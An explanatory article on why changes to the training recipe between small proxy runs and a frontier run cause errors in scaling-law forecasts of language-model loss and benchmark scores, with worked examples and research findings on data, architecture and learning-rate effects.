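# Recipe changes between small training runs and frontier runs as a source of error in capability forecasts

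## What is a forecast from small training runs, and what is a recipe?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on a large body of text, adjusting its many internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions improve. The largest models cost so much that a developer can usually train one only once. So developers first train a series of much smaller models, fit a curve to the results and extend the curve to the size they plan to build. The small training runs are called proxy runs, and the large one is the target run. This forecast can be wrong because the target run is too far beyond the largest proxy run. It can also be wrong because the developer changed the data, the model's design or the course of training after the proxy runs, so that the target run is no longer just a larger version of them.

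Much of the demand for such forecasts comes from budgeting. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) lists the decisions at stake: which text to train on, which architecture to adopt and which training method to use. A wrong choice costs far more in a large run than in a small one. The other motive is safety, since a developer, or a government overseeing one, would like to know before training whether a model may have dangerous capabilities, so that there is time to prepare precautions. This is possible only if capabilities are predictable from scale, so *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) calls for evaluations designed for predictability, especially for complex and important capabilities.

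### Pretraining, tokens, loss and compute

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers then post-train the model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. For example, Meta pretrained the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and a tokenizer splits text into tokens. Tokenizers differ in how they split text. On a sample of English, Llama 3's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters per token, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's.

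At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. This is zero for a probability of one, about 0.69 nats for one half, and about 2.3 nats for one in ten. The loss is the average of these penalties, and lower is better. Because the average is per token, losses from models with different tokenizers are not comparable. To compare such models, researchers use bits per byte, which is the total penalty in bits divided by the number of bytes in the text.

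Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP. For an ordinary model, C ≈ 6ND is a good approximation, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For the largest Llama 3 model, this gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is the figure Meta reports.

### The scaling law

Loss falls with scale in a regular way. *Scaling laws* became a standard tool for language models after *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and the most familiar formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

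L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training it on a limited amount of text. Researchers estimate the constants E, A, B, a and b by fitting the formula to finished runs.

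A simpler version uses compute alone:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

C is training compute, E is again the loss that no amount of compute removes, and α sets how fast the rest shrinks. (This A differs from the A above.) The compute-only form follows from the longer one if the developer always splits compute between parameters and tokens to minimize loss. N and D then both grow as powers of C, and the two shrinking terms fall at the same rate and merge into a single term with α = ab/(a + b). *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI used the compute-only form for GPT-4 and fitted it to smaller "models trained using the same methodology".

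*Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) explains that researchers fit the compute-only law to the lowest loss reached at each compute budget, whereas fitting the law in N and D requires well-tuned runs across many combinations of model size and training length. Only the law in N and D can represent a developer's decision to train a smaller model on more text, because the compute-only law already assumes one way of dividing the budget.

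### From loss to a test score

Developers care more about what a model can do than about its loss, and they usually measure this as accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Accuracy is hard to extrapolate directly because small models often do no better than guessing. One example comes from Delphi, a family of open models trained specifically for scaling research. The description of one Delphi model, marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, notes that below roughly 10^21 FLOP, scores stay near chance even while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

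Forecasters usually work in two steps. They predict a loss from compute and then predict accuracy from that loss, as Meta did for Llama 3.

1. The team trained proxy runs at compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, with models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters. At each budget it tried several model sizes, drew a parabola through the losses and took the lowest point as the best use of that budget.
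2. For these best models it fitted the relation between training compute and loss on the benchmark itself, meaning the penalty for the correct answer to each question rather than for general text.
3. It fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, from that loss to accuracy. This is the loss-to-task link.
4. It put the target's compute into the first fit, read off a loss, put that loss into the second fit and read off an accuracy.

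The target used about 3,800 times as much compute as the largest proxy budget, so both curves had to hold well outside the range of the small runs.

Some invented numbers make the procedure concrete. Suppose the proxy runs give L = 1.7 + 10·C^(−0.05). The loss is then 2.70 at 10^20 FLOP, 2.49 at 10^22 and, by extrapolation, 2.26 at 10^25. Suppose too that the benchmark has four answer choices, so that guessing earns 25%, and that the fitted link is

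accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(10(L − 2.3)))

The three losses correspond to accuracies of about 26%, 34% and 69%. A developer looking only at scores from the small runs would see performance barely better than chance, while the forecast is about 69%. The steep part of the S-shaped curve, where most of the improvement happens, lies beyond every proxy run in this example. The small runs therefore provide little information about where it lies, and a modest error in the predicted loss produces a large error in the predicted score.

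In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) predict the task loss from model size and data size as separate inputs, instead of from compute. Other researchers skip the task loss and fit accuracy directly to compute, as Patel and colleagues note in their review of the field.

### What counts as the recipe

In all these methods, the forecaster treats the small runs and the large run as members of one family. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) define the training recipe as all controllable parts of model training, including the data, the tokenizer, the architecture, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the schedule, and the length and stages of training.

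If a recipe meant a run's exact settings, every forecast from small runs to a larger one would be a forecast across recipes, because larger models need different settings. König and colleagues address this with a scaling recipe, which specifies how the settings change with model size. In their view, a proxy run is a scaled-down run that uses the same scaling recipe as the target run.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, is the standard example. Its best value usually falls as models grow. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, includes a table in which the rate drops from 6.0 × 10^-4 for the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, to 0.6 × 10^-4 for the largest, with 175 billion. A developer could train the smaller models in that table, fit a curve to their losses, and then train the largest at its listed rate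 without changing the recipe, even though no proxy run used that rate. The curve describes how loss falls when the learning rate follows the rule, and the large run follows it. Using the smallest model's rate for the largest would change the recipe.

Suppose the same developer keeps every setting in the table but replaces half of the web text with computer code. The recipe has changed, even though every number still matches the plan, because no proxy run measured how loss falls on the new mixture. A change is part of the scaling recipe only if the developer fixed the rule for it in advance and the proxy runs followed that rule. A planned increase in the share of code as models grow would therefore be part of the recipe if the small runs had followed the same plan.

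Developers find such rules by experiment. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) tried six or seven learning rates on each of four small models and held back a larger model as a test. As part of their rule, the Delphi developers multiply the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is a reference length. Other things equal, a run ten times as long gets about half the learning rate.

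A bad scaling recipe can also make a forecast less accurate, even if the recipe doesn't change. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) implied that a tenfold increase in compute should go mostly into a larger model, with 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow about equally. They traced part of the disagreement to the earlier study's use of one fixed learning-rate schedule for all models, which made short training runs look worse than they were.

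Four other ingredients of a recipe need a word of explanation, besides the data mixture and the tokenizer:

- A *mixture-of-experts* (MoE) model sends each token through only some of its parameters, the active ones. The held-back model in the learning-rate study has 12 billion parameters in total and 1.3 billion active.
- *Distillation* means training a model on the outputs or output probabilities of another model, the teacher, in place of or alongside ordinary text.
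- *Mid-training* is a late phase of pretraining in which the developer switches to a different, usually higher-quality, data mixture while the learning rate falls. Meta and others use the word *annealing* for much the same thing.
- *Tokens per parameter*, D divided by N, is the usual measure of how long a model trains relative to its size.

### Four ways for recipes to come apart

Extrapolation can fail even when the recipe stays the same. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 scaling-law papers and found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a scaling law can be accurately extrapolated. Only 13 of the 51 papers involved models with more than 2 billion parameters. König and colleagues write that the main threat to any study of proxy runs is that its results may not carry over to a larger scale, or even to another recipe, and that only further experiments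 at a larger scale can show whether they do. The assumption that the recipe stays the same can also fail at several points in a project.

Developers often change the recipe after the proxy runs but before the target run. For example, a team might finish training its small models and then adopt a better filter for web pages or a new tokenizer. It can repeat the proxy runs under the new recipe, which takes more compute, or keep the old curve and hope it still applies. When Meta chose the data mixture for Llama 3, it did not reuse one mixture's curve for the others. It trained several small models on each candidate mixture to predict a large model's performance, then tested the chosen candidate on a larger model.

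Changes during the target run are harder to guard against. Better data may arrive halfway through, training may become unstable, or the budget may change. One of the target models that Bhagia and colleagues forecast, with 7 billion parameters, stopped training at 3.9 trillion tokens of a planned 5 trillion, so its learning rate never finished declining as scheduled. A forecast made before the run is based on the plan, which the actual training may not follow.

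Frontier runs also include stages that the proxy runs never had. After the main part of pretraining, Meta trained Llama 3 further to extend its context window from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and then post-trained it in several rounds. A curve fitted to small models that have only been pretrained gives a forecast for a large model that has only been pretrained, even if the developer releases a version with further training. Bhagia and colleagues stayed within this limit by measuring their target models before the annealing stage.

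A forecaster can also introduce a different recipe when fitting the curve, even if the proxy runs and the target match in every respect. Small models cover only the flat beginning of the S-curve relating loss to accuracy, so the forecaster may add stronger models to fit the rest. Meta added Llama 2 models to the second step of its Llama 3 forecast, though they had a different data mixture and tokenizer. The Delphi developers likewise fit their loss-to-task link on a pool of outside models. Both methods assume that models with equal loss have roughly equal accuracy, whatever their recipes. However, Patel and colleagues cite evidence from 2023 that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially in task performance.

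## How does a recipe change become forecast error?

A two-step forecast predicts loss with the scaling law L = E + A·C^(−α), then uses a loss-to-task link to convert the predicted loss into a test score. A recipe change causes forecast error by altering one or more of the floor E, the coefficient A, the exponent α and the loss-to-task link, so that the target run no longer follows the curves the forecaster fitted. The part of the loss above the floor, A·C^(−α), is called the excess loss.

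### The floor

If a recipe change lowers only the loss floor, it lowers the loss by the same amount at every scale. The forecast error is then the same number of nats whether the target run uses ten times or ten thousand times the compute of the largest proxy run.

A recipe can change the floor, E, even though E stands for the unpredictability of text. Forecasters measure loss on a fixed set of test text, and the fitted E includes all the loss that more compute fails to remove. For a model trained on web pages and tested on legal documents, that can include a lasting penalty for the mismatch. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) proposes an additive law in which the data mixture shifts the floor. As *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) writes it out, the mixture has its own term, and the terms for model size and training tokens don't depend on it, so a new mixture changes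 only the floor. The 2025 paper also proposes a joint law, in which the mixture changes both the floor and the coefficients of those two terms, but not their exponents. The joint law often had a significantly lower estimation error.

### The coefficient, or a constant compute multiplier

Suppose a new recipe gets as much out of each unit of compute as the old recipe got out of m units. Its loss follows from replacing C with mC:

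A·(mC)^(−α) = (A·m^(−α))·C^(−α)

A constant compute multiplier m is therefore equivalent to a lower coefficient. If the coefficient falls from A to A′, then m = (A/A′)^(1/α). With α = 0.05, the exponent 1/α is 20, so a 1% lower coefficient gives a multiplier of 1.22. Large gains in efficiency can thus correspond to small differences in loss.

When a recipe change lowers the loss floor, its compute multiplier rises with scale. Once the new recipe's loss is below the old floor, the old recipe can't match it with any amount of compute.

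### The exponent

Now suppose that the new recipe has a different exponent, α′, and that the two curves meet at C₀, the compute of the largest proxy run. At the target's compute, C, the ratio of the forecast excess loss to the actual excess loss is

(C/C₀)^(α′ − α)

This ratio is one at the largest proxy run and moves further from one with each tenfold increase in scale. With a constant multiplier, the ratio is instead m^α at every scale. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, use a ratio of the same form to test whether the gap between two kinds of test text closes as models grow. They interpret a difference in exponents only if it passes a significance test, because small differences can easily arise by chance.

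An exponent change can also be written as a multiplier that depends on compute, (C/C₀)^(α′/α − 1). Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define efficiency gains this way in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, as a function of compute. They compared the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an excess loss of 3.4 nats and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The post-2017 transformer improvements they tested barely changed the exponent. Their largest transformer had only about 29 million parameters, so both results come from models far below frontier scale.

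In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) measured both patterns with larger models, in runs of up to about 10^20 FLOP. Adding layers to a standard transformer gave a multiplier of about 1.08 across the whole range. A second design starts training with fewer layers and copies a block of them partway through. Its multiplier rose from 1.30 at 10^18 FLOP to 1.55 at 10^20. On a second dataset, the fitted curves project a multiplier of 2.7 at 10^25, though the largest run used to test them was about 1.2 × 10^21. A developer who measured the second design's multiplier at 10^18 and assumed it was constant would underestimate the large model.

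Chen and colleagues say the conventional wisdom is that architecture generally changes only the constants. Their result is recent and comes from one research group, but it is reason enough to check whether a multiplier is constant. Published estimates disagree on whether the advantage of mixture-of-experts models is constant or grows with compute.

### The loss-to-task link

The link shifts when two recipes reach the same loss but earn different scores, and differences in training data are one known cause. Whether a change shows up in the link or in the scaling law depends partly on which loss the forecaster predicts. If a developer adds mathematics text to the training mixture, the loss on general text may barely move while the score on a mathematics benchmark rises. A forecaster who predicts general loss will see this as a shifted link. If the forecaster instead predicts the loss on the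 benchmark's own answers, as Meta did for Llama 3, much of the improvement would show up in the scaling law.

The link also depends on the test format. Held and colleagues tried several formats for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. When they scored only the letter of the answer, accuracy reached 82.0%, but scale explained 28% of the variation in loss. When they scored the text of the answer without listing the options, scale explained 68% of the variation, but accuracy fell to 57.7%. Listing the options and scoring the letter and text together gave 81.3% accuracy, with scale explaining 61% of the variation. A forecaster who changes the format between the proxy runs and the target can therefore shift the link even if the recipe stays the same.

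### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The old recipe follows the curve from the previous section, L = 1.7 + 10·C^(−0.05), and its largest proxy run uses 10^20 FLOP, where the excess loss is exactly 1 nat. The target run uses 10,000 times as much compute, 10^24 FLOP, and the predicted excess loss under the old recipe is 10,000^(−0.05) = 0.631 nats.

The developer changes the recipe before the target run. The table shows how far the actual loss falls below the old forecast under three possible changes, for targets at different distances from the largest proxy run.

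| Target compute ÷ largest proxy | Excess loss forecast from the old recipe | Floor lower by 0.02 | Compute efficiency doubled (m = 2) | Exponent 0.055 instead of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.020 | 0.034 | 0.000 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.020 | 0.027 | 0.018 |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.028 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.501 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.033 |

Doubling the compute efficiency lowers the target's loss by about 0.021 nats. The forecast excess loss is 3.5% too high at every distance, so the error in nats shrinks along with the excess loss. Raising the exponent to 0.055 makes no difference at the largest proxy run but lowers the target's loss by about 0.028 nats. A developer who tested this change only at 10^20 FLOP would conclude that it did nothing, although at the target it has the same effect as using 2.5 times as much compute.

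These numbers are small beside a total loss of about 2.3 nats, but their effect on a benchmark score depends on the link. In the earlier example, the link's midpoint, where accuracy is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, is at a loss of 2.3. The forecast from the old recipe is a loss of 2.33 and an accuracy of about 57%. With doubled efficiency, the model would score about 61%. With the higher exponent, which lowers the loss by 0.028 nats, it would score about 62%, roughly 5 points above the forecast. If the loss forecast is right but the new recipe moves the link's midpoint by 0.05 nats, to 2.35, the model scores about 66%, an error of 9 points. With both the higher exponent and the shifted link, it scores about 71%, an error of 14 points.

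The errors are this large only because the target is close to the midpoint, where the S-curve is steepest. On a harder benchmark with its midpoint at 2.0, the same 0.028 nats would raise the score by less than one point. So the same recipe change can cause very different forecast errors on different benchmarks.

The exponent of 0.05 doesn't exaggerate the effects, since several measured exponents are higher. Gundlach and colleagues obtained 0.093 for their transformers and cite 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues, who used a different tokenizer and data. With α = 0.093 and the same starting point, doubled efficiency would lower the target's loss by 0.027 nats, and an exponent one-tenth higher would lower it by 0.035.

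### Why an uncorrected forecast should tend to be too low

Every change in the example improved the model. Changes in practice should tend to do the same, because developers adopt the ones they expect to help, usually after seeing them help in small runs. If developers are right more often than not, the target will have a lower loss and higher scores than the old curve predicts. An uncorrected forecast should then tend to underestimate capability, as some published forecasts have.

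This is an argument about incentives, not a measurement, and it can fail in several ways.

Developers sometimes change a recipe to improve something other than the loss. They may accept a somewhat higher loss for the same training compute if the model is cheaper to run. Chen and colleagues measured one such trade-off, in which a model saves memory by reusing a single set of parameters for several passes through the same layers. In their runs without repeated data, models that shared parameters needed between 6% and 16% more compute to reach the same loss as versions with separate parameters. If a developer adopted sharing after fitting the curve, the old forecast would be too optimistic.

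A change can also help some tasks and harm others. Replacing web text with computer code might raise a programming score and lower a score on obscure facts, while the average across benchmarks improves. A forecaster therefore can't infer from the developer's decision to adopt the change whether a forecast for any single benchmark will be too high or too low. This matters particularly for safety forecasts, because developers are rarely trying to improve dangerous capabilities. A developer who removes text about pathogens wants the model to do worse on that subject, and a forecast from proxy runs trained on unfiltered data would be too high.

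Developers make some recipe changes because they have to. Chen and colleagues expect developers to repeat training data more as compute outgrows the supply of high-quality text, and repeated tokens improve a model less than fresh ones. If the proxy runs used only fresh text and the target run has to repeat text, the target's recipe is worse than the proxies'.

Finally, a gain in small runs may disappear in large ones. Chen and colleagues found this even within the range of compute they tested. In one version of the parameter-sharing design, they enlarged only the repeated layers and kept the number of layers before and after them fixed. At the largest budgets, this version's multiplier fell below one, meaning it was less efficient than a standard transformer. Poor tuning can have a similar effect. When they trained a modified architecture with the standard transformer's settings, the modified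 architecture's advantage in the exponent vanished. A developer who adopts a new architecture late and has no time to retune it may get much less than the published gain.

The argument is therefore most convincing for changes that the developer tested at several scales and adopted to improve what the forecast measures. Even then, it gives only the direction of the error. The size is harder to work out, especially when several changes are made together, because their gains don't just multiply. Gundlach and colleagues measured the improvements separating their LSTM from a modern transformer one at a time, and the product of the gains was 21.7, but the combined improvements gave a gain of only 7.9.

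### What a proxy run can establish

König and colleagues treat questions like these as problems of causal inference. In their notation, ψ is a training recipe, a is a change to it (the treatment) and y is an outcome such as loss or a benchmark score. The effect of the change is

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here E means an average over random variation between runs, not the floor, and ∅ means no change. The effect is the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it, for one particular recipe. The ideal experiment would train the target many times both ways, which nobody can afford. A developer measures the effect on a scaled-down recipe, ψ′, instead, and the result carries over if

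τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′)

König and colleagues call this condition the external validity of the proxy recipe. They distinguish it from three other requirements, which they adapt from the social sciences. Statistical validity means that the estimate is reliable despite a limited number of noisy runs. Internal validity means that the change caused the difference. Construct validity means that the experiment measures what the researcher set out to study. Proxy runs do well on these three because the developer controls the experiment, can do many small runs, and can apply the intended change and measure the intended outcome. But no number of small runs can establish external validity, because it depends partly on a model that the developer hasn't trained.

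The worked example shows how demanding the condition is. Doubling compute efficiency lowers the loss by 0.034 nats at the largest proxy run and by 0.021 nats at the target, so the effect transfers as a compute multiplier but not in nats. A claim that a result transfers therefore needs to specify the unit. When the exponent changes, the multiplier also depends on scale. König and colleagues consider such an effect still useful if it varies predictably, because the developer can then fit a scaling law to it, but applying that law at the target scale again assumes external validity.

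Using an uncorrected forecast means assuming that all the changes since the proxy runs have a combined effect of zero at the target's scale. This is a much stronger assumption than the one needed when the recipe stays fixed, which is only that the old curve continues. A corrected forecast replaces the zero with an estimate, but that estimate has to hold at the target's scale and in a recipe that may contain other changes. König and colleagues cite evidence that conclusions about data selection can flip when researchers vary other training settings, so it isn't safe to assume that the estimate will hold in a changed recipe either.

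Recipe differences can also cause error in the second step of a forecast when the forecaster fits the link on outside models, as the Delphi developers do. König and colleagues point out that pooling model families improves statistical precision but averages over differences between the families. If each recipe has its own link, adding outside models gives a more precise estimate of an average link, which may differ from the target model's.

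### Recipe error and fitting uncertainty

Forecasts from proxy runs would have some error even if the recipe never changed, because forecasters estimate E, A and α from a limited number of noisy runs. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) shows that uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast's range in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the proxy runs. In the worked example, an error of 0.001 in the fitted exponent moves the predicted loss by about 0.002 nats at ten times the largest proxy run's compute, and by about 0.006 nats at 10,000 times. At that distance, an error of 0.005 would move it by about 0.03 nats, roughly as much as the recipe change that raised the exponent to 0.055.

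We therefore can't tell from a single miss of 0.03 nats what caused it. Chen and colleagues report a miss of that size without a recipe change. They used small runs to predict the loss of a 7.4-billion-parameter model that followed the same scaling recipe and used only eight times the compute of the largest fitted run. The model's loss was 0.03 nats below the forecast. On the benchmark suite they used, the forecast was 0.384 and the actual score was 0.387.

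More proxy runs under the old recipe, with different random seeds and a wider range of compute, reduce fitting uncertainty but not recipe error, because they only measure the old recipe's curve more precisely. An error bar computed from the scatter of those runs therefore leaves out recipe error. Zhao and Ren's illustrative 90% band assumes that the floor is known and that the power law holds, and they note separately that a change in the data or the optimization can alter the curve itself. A developer who changes the recipe and reports only this kind of band will overstate the certainty of the forecast.

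Rerunning the proxies under the new recipe shows that the curve has changed, but not always which part of it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new recipe lowers the floor in the worked example by 0.1 nats and leaves A and α alone. The developer reruns the proxies between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP and fits them with the old floor. The fitted exponent is about 0.055, so the developer would report a better exponent even though only the floor had changed. Chen and colleagues' comparison could have this problem, because they estimated the floor from the standard transformer and used it for every other architecture. The new fit's error in predicted loss is only 0.012 nats at 10^24 FLOP, but it reaches 0.020 nats at 10^26 and keeps growing for several more orders of magnitude.

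## How much does changing the training data matter?

Changing the training data can shift both the scaling law and the relationship between loss and task performance. The evidence about the second is more direct, because researchers have changed the data while keeping the rest of the recipe the same.

### Equal loss, different test results

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The researchers plotted each checkpoint's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Checkpoints from one training setup formed a smooth curve. The researchers then changed one factor, such as the data or the learning rate, and checked whether the resulting models fell on the old curve or formed a new one. They trained some of these models themselves and took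 others from public releases.

The curves follow a shifted power law:

L_test = K·(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

L_text is the loss on general text and L_test is the loss on the benchmark's answers. E_text and E_test are the floors of those two losses, and K and κ are fitted constants. We'd expect this form if each loss follows its own compute-only scaling law. If the excess loss is A·C^(−α) on general text and B·C^(−β) on the benchmark, where C is compute, eliminating C leaves a power law between the two excess losses, with exponent κ = β/α.

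The same algebra suggests that a link fitted earlier should still hold after a recipe change that multiplies the effective compute by the same factor for both losses, because the model only moves along the curve. A change that helps one kind of text more than the other moves the model off the curve and should make the link less accurate. New training data is likely to do this, since adding text on a subject mostly improves prediction on that subject.

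The experimental results support this. Changing the pretraining data shifted the curve substantially, whatever the architecture. Even models trained on the same dataset with and without duplicates fell on slightly different curves. Changing the tokenizer or architecture generally had only a small effect, and changing the model size, context length or optimizer settings had almost none.

Three of the models show how large the shift can be. All three have the Llama architecture and 417 million parameters, and each had trained on about 8 billion tokens. One trained on FineWeb-Edu (web pages selected for educational value), one on C4 (a broader collection of filtered web pages), and one on the Pile (a mix of books, papers, code, web pages and other sources, here without its copyrighted parts).

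| Training data | Average loss on five general text collections | Answer loss, HellaSwag | Answer loss, MMLU | Average answer loss, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| The Pile | 3.41 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 4.68 |

The models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same average loss on general text, but their losses on MMLU's answers differ by more than 3. The C4 model is slightly better on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a short passage. The model trained on the Pile has the lowest general loss of the three but the highest loss on HellaSwag. A forecaster who fitted the link between general loss and benchmark loss on C4 models, then applied it to a model trained on FineWeb-Edu, would predict its HellaSwag loss almost correctly but be badly wrong about MMLU.

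These numbers are losses, which don't translate directly into test scores. One of the models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied never did better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, a science exam, although its answer loss followed the power law closely. Two small models may therefore differ greatly in answer loss but not in accuracy. The models the researchers trained themselves had only about 420 million parameters. They think larger models are unlikely to behave differently, but they could test this only on a limited set of public models, some of which had too few checkpoints to fit a curve.

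### The choice of test text matters too

A forecaster comparing models trained on different data needs to measure their loss on the same text. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that the choice of text can decide which dataset looks better. They reanalyzed models that other researchers had trained on either C4 or RedPajama, two large web-based datasets. When they measured loss on C4 text, both groups of models followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured loss on code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 appeared much better at HellaSwag for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the two measures gave opposite rankings of the datasets.

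This is probably because RedPajama contains much more code than C4. A model trained on C4 predicts code worse than its general ability would suggest, so if it has the same loss on code as a model trained on RedPajama, it is the stronger model of English. Both measures are valid, but a link fitted with either one is specific to the text used to measure loss, the training data and the task, and may not hold if any of the three changes.

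Lourie and colleagues also checked whether scores on 46 tasks from the earlier study improved smoothly as a linear function of the exponential of the loss. They did for 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

This count makes forecasting look somewhat harder than it is, because a task whose scores jump can still follow an S-shaped curve like the one Meta used for Llama 3. Some failures also came from the experiment rather than the task. Lourie and colleagues compared ten of the tasks across two studies that shared some training datasets. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in one study but not in the other, where the models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal it. CommonsenseQA's trend was clean in one study and irregular in the other, and the studies used different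 numbers of answer choices.

### Data also changes the scaling law

The first step of a forecast is just as vulnerable to changes in the training data. For *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2026), Ardalani, Kang and colleagues trained over 2,000 models, with between 100 million and 8 billion parameters, on 23 datasets, which they call QualityPajama. All the datasets come from the same web crawl. For 14 of them, the researchers filtered the pages, for instance by removing offensive content or duplicates. The other nine contain text that a language model had rewritten, either alone or mixed with ordinary web text.

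The researchers fitted the scaling law L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b separately for each dataset. Every constant changed with the data, including the exponents. Across 12 of the filtered datasets, the exponent for model size (a) ranged from 0.34 to 0.43, and the exponent for training tokens (b) ranged from 0.18 to 0.25.

An early filter, which removed offensive pages, raised the model-size exponent from 0.351 to 0.434 and lowered the token exponent from 0.254 to 0.198. Suppose a developer makes a model 100 times larger and trains it on 100 times as many tokens. Under the old exponents, the model-size term would shrink by a factor of 5.0 and the token term by a factor of 3.2. Under the new exponents, the factors are 7.4 and 2.5. A forecast for the filtered data that used the old exponents would therefore underestimate the reduction in the model-size term and overestimate the reduction in the token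 term. The net error depends on how large each term is at the start.

Ardalani and colleagues also found that higher exponents tend to come with higher coefficients. A dataset whose loss falls quickly with scale therefore often starts from a higher loss. The fitted curves for different datasets cross frequently, so the best dataset for a small model may not be the best for a large one.

The data also affects how a developer should divide compute between model size and training tokens. The law fitted to the dataset before offensive pages were removed implies that a developer with ten times the compute should use about 3.0 times the parameters and 3.3 times the tokens. After the removal, the fitted law implies about 2.0 times the parameters and 5.0 times the tokens. A compute-only scaling law has one such division built into it, so a change in the data can make the planned model the wrong size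 as well as change its loss.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" and Hoffmann and colleagues recommended very different ways to divide compute between model size and training tokens, and the learning-rate schedule explained only part of the disagreement. In 2024 the developers of DeepSeek LLM suggested that differences in training data might also have contributed. QualityPajama provides a much broader test of whether data can have such an effect.

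However, its most dramatic numbers call for caution because they are extrapolated from models with at most 8 billion parameters. At the compute used for the largest Llama 3 model, the fitted laws give optimal numbers of tokens per parameter that differ by a factor of up to 182 between datasets. Removing exact duplicates, which shrinks the dataset to 83% of its original size, appears to give a 100-fold gain in compute efficiency. Nobody has measured either figure at that scale.

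The fits are also fragile. The fitted floor is 0.50 before removing duplicates and 0.05 after removing exact duplicates, and a floor of 0.05 would mean that text is almost perfectly predictable. A lower floor makes the compute multiplier grow with scale, so an error in the floor can greatly inflate the projected gain. In an appendix, the researchers report that the standard formula gave a floor below 0.1 for 59% of the pairs of training and test data they examined, which they call incompatible with theory. With a more stable fitting method, they found the same qualitative differences between datasets.

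All the runs used a peak learning rate of 3 × 10^-4, regardless of model size or dataset. The best rate usually falls as models grow, and it can differ between datasets, so some of the differences in exponents could reflect poor tuning. The finding that data can change the exponents is better supported than any particular multiplier derived from them.

### Why the best mixture depends on model size

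Developers often decide what share of the training text should be code, mathematics, reference works and so on, but rarely choose between whole datasets. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026) explain in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* why the best shares may change as models grow.

They treat a model's parameters as a limited capacity that training divides among different kinds of text. Giving more capacity to mathematics lowers the loss on mathematics, but leaves less for everything else. Training settles on the division that minimizes the total loss, with each kind of text weighted by its share of the mixture. The researchers solve this optimization problem approximately and obtain

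L = C + Σ K_i / (s_i^(α_i) · M^(β_i))

Here C is a constant, not compute, M is the model's size, and s_i is the i-th kind of text's share of the mixture. K_i, α_i and β_i are constants for that kind of text. Each term shrinks as its text's share or the model's size increases.

If all the exponents β_i were equal, model size would scale every term by the same factor, and the best mixture would be the same at every size. When the exponents differ, the terms that shrink more slowly make up more of the loss in a large model, so the best mixture for that model gives a larger share to the text those terms correspond to.

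Suppose, as an invented example, that a mixture contains only reference text and mathematics, with β equal to 0.25 for reference text and 0.35 for mathematics, and α equal to 0.23 for both. If equal shares are best for a small model, the best mixture for a model 100 times larger is about 59% reference text and 41% mathematics. A developer who switched to that mixture would get a better model than by keeping the small runs' equal shares, but the curve fitted to the small runs would no longer be valid.

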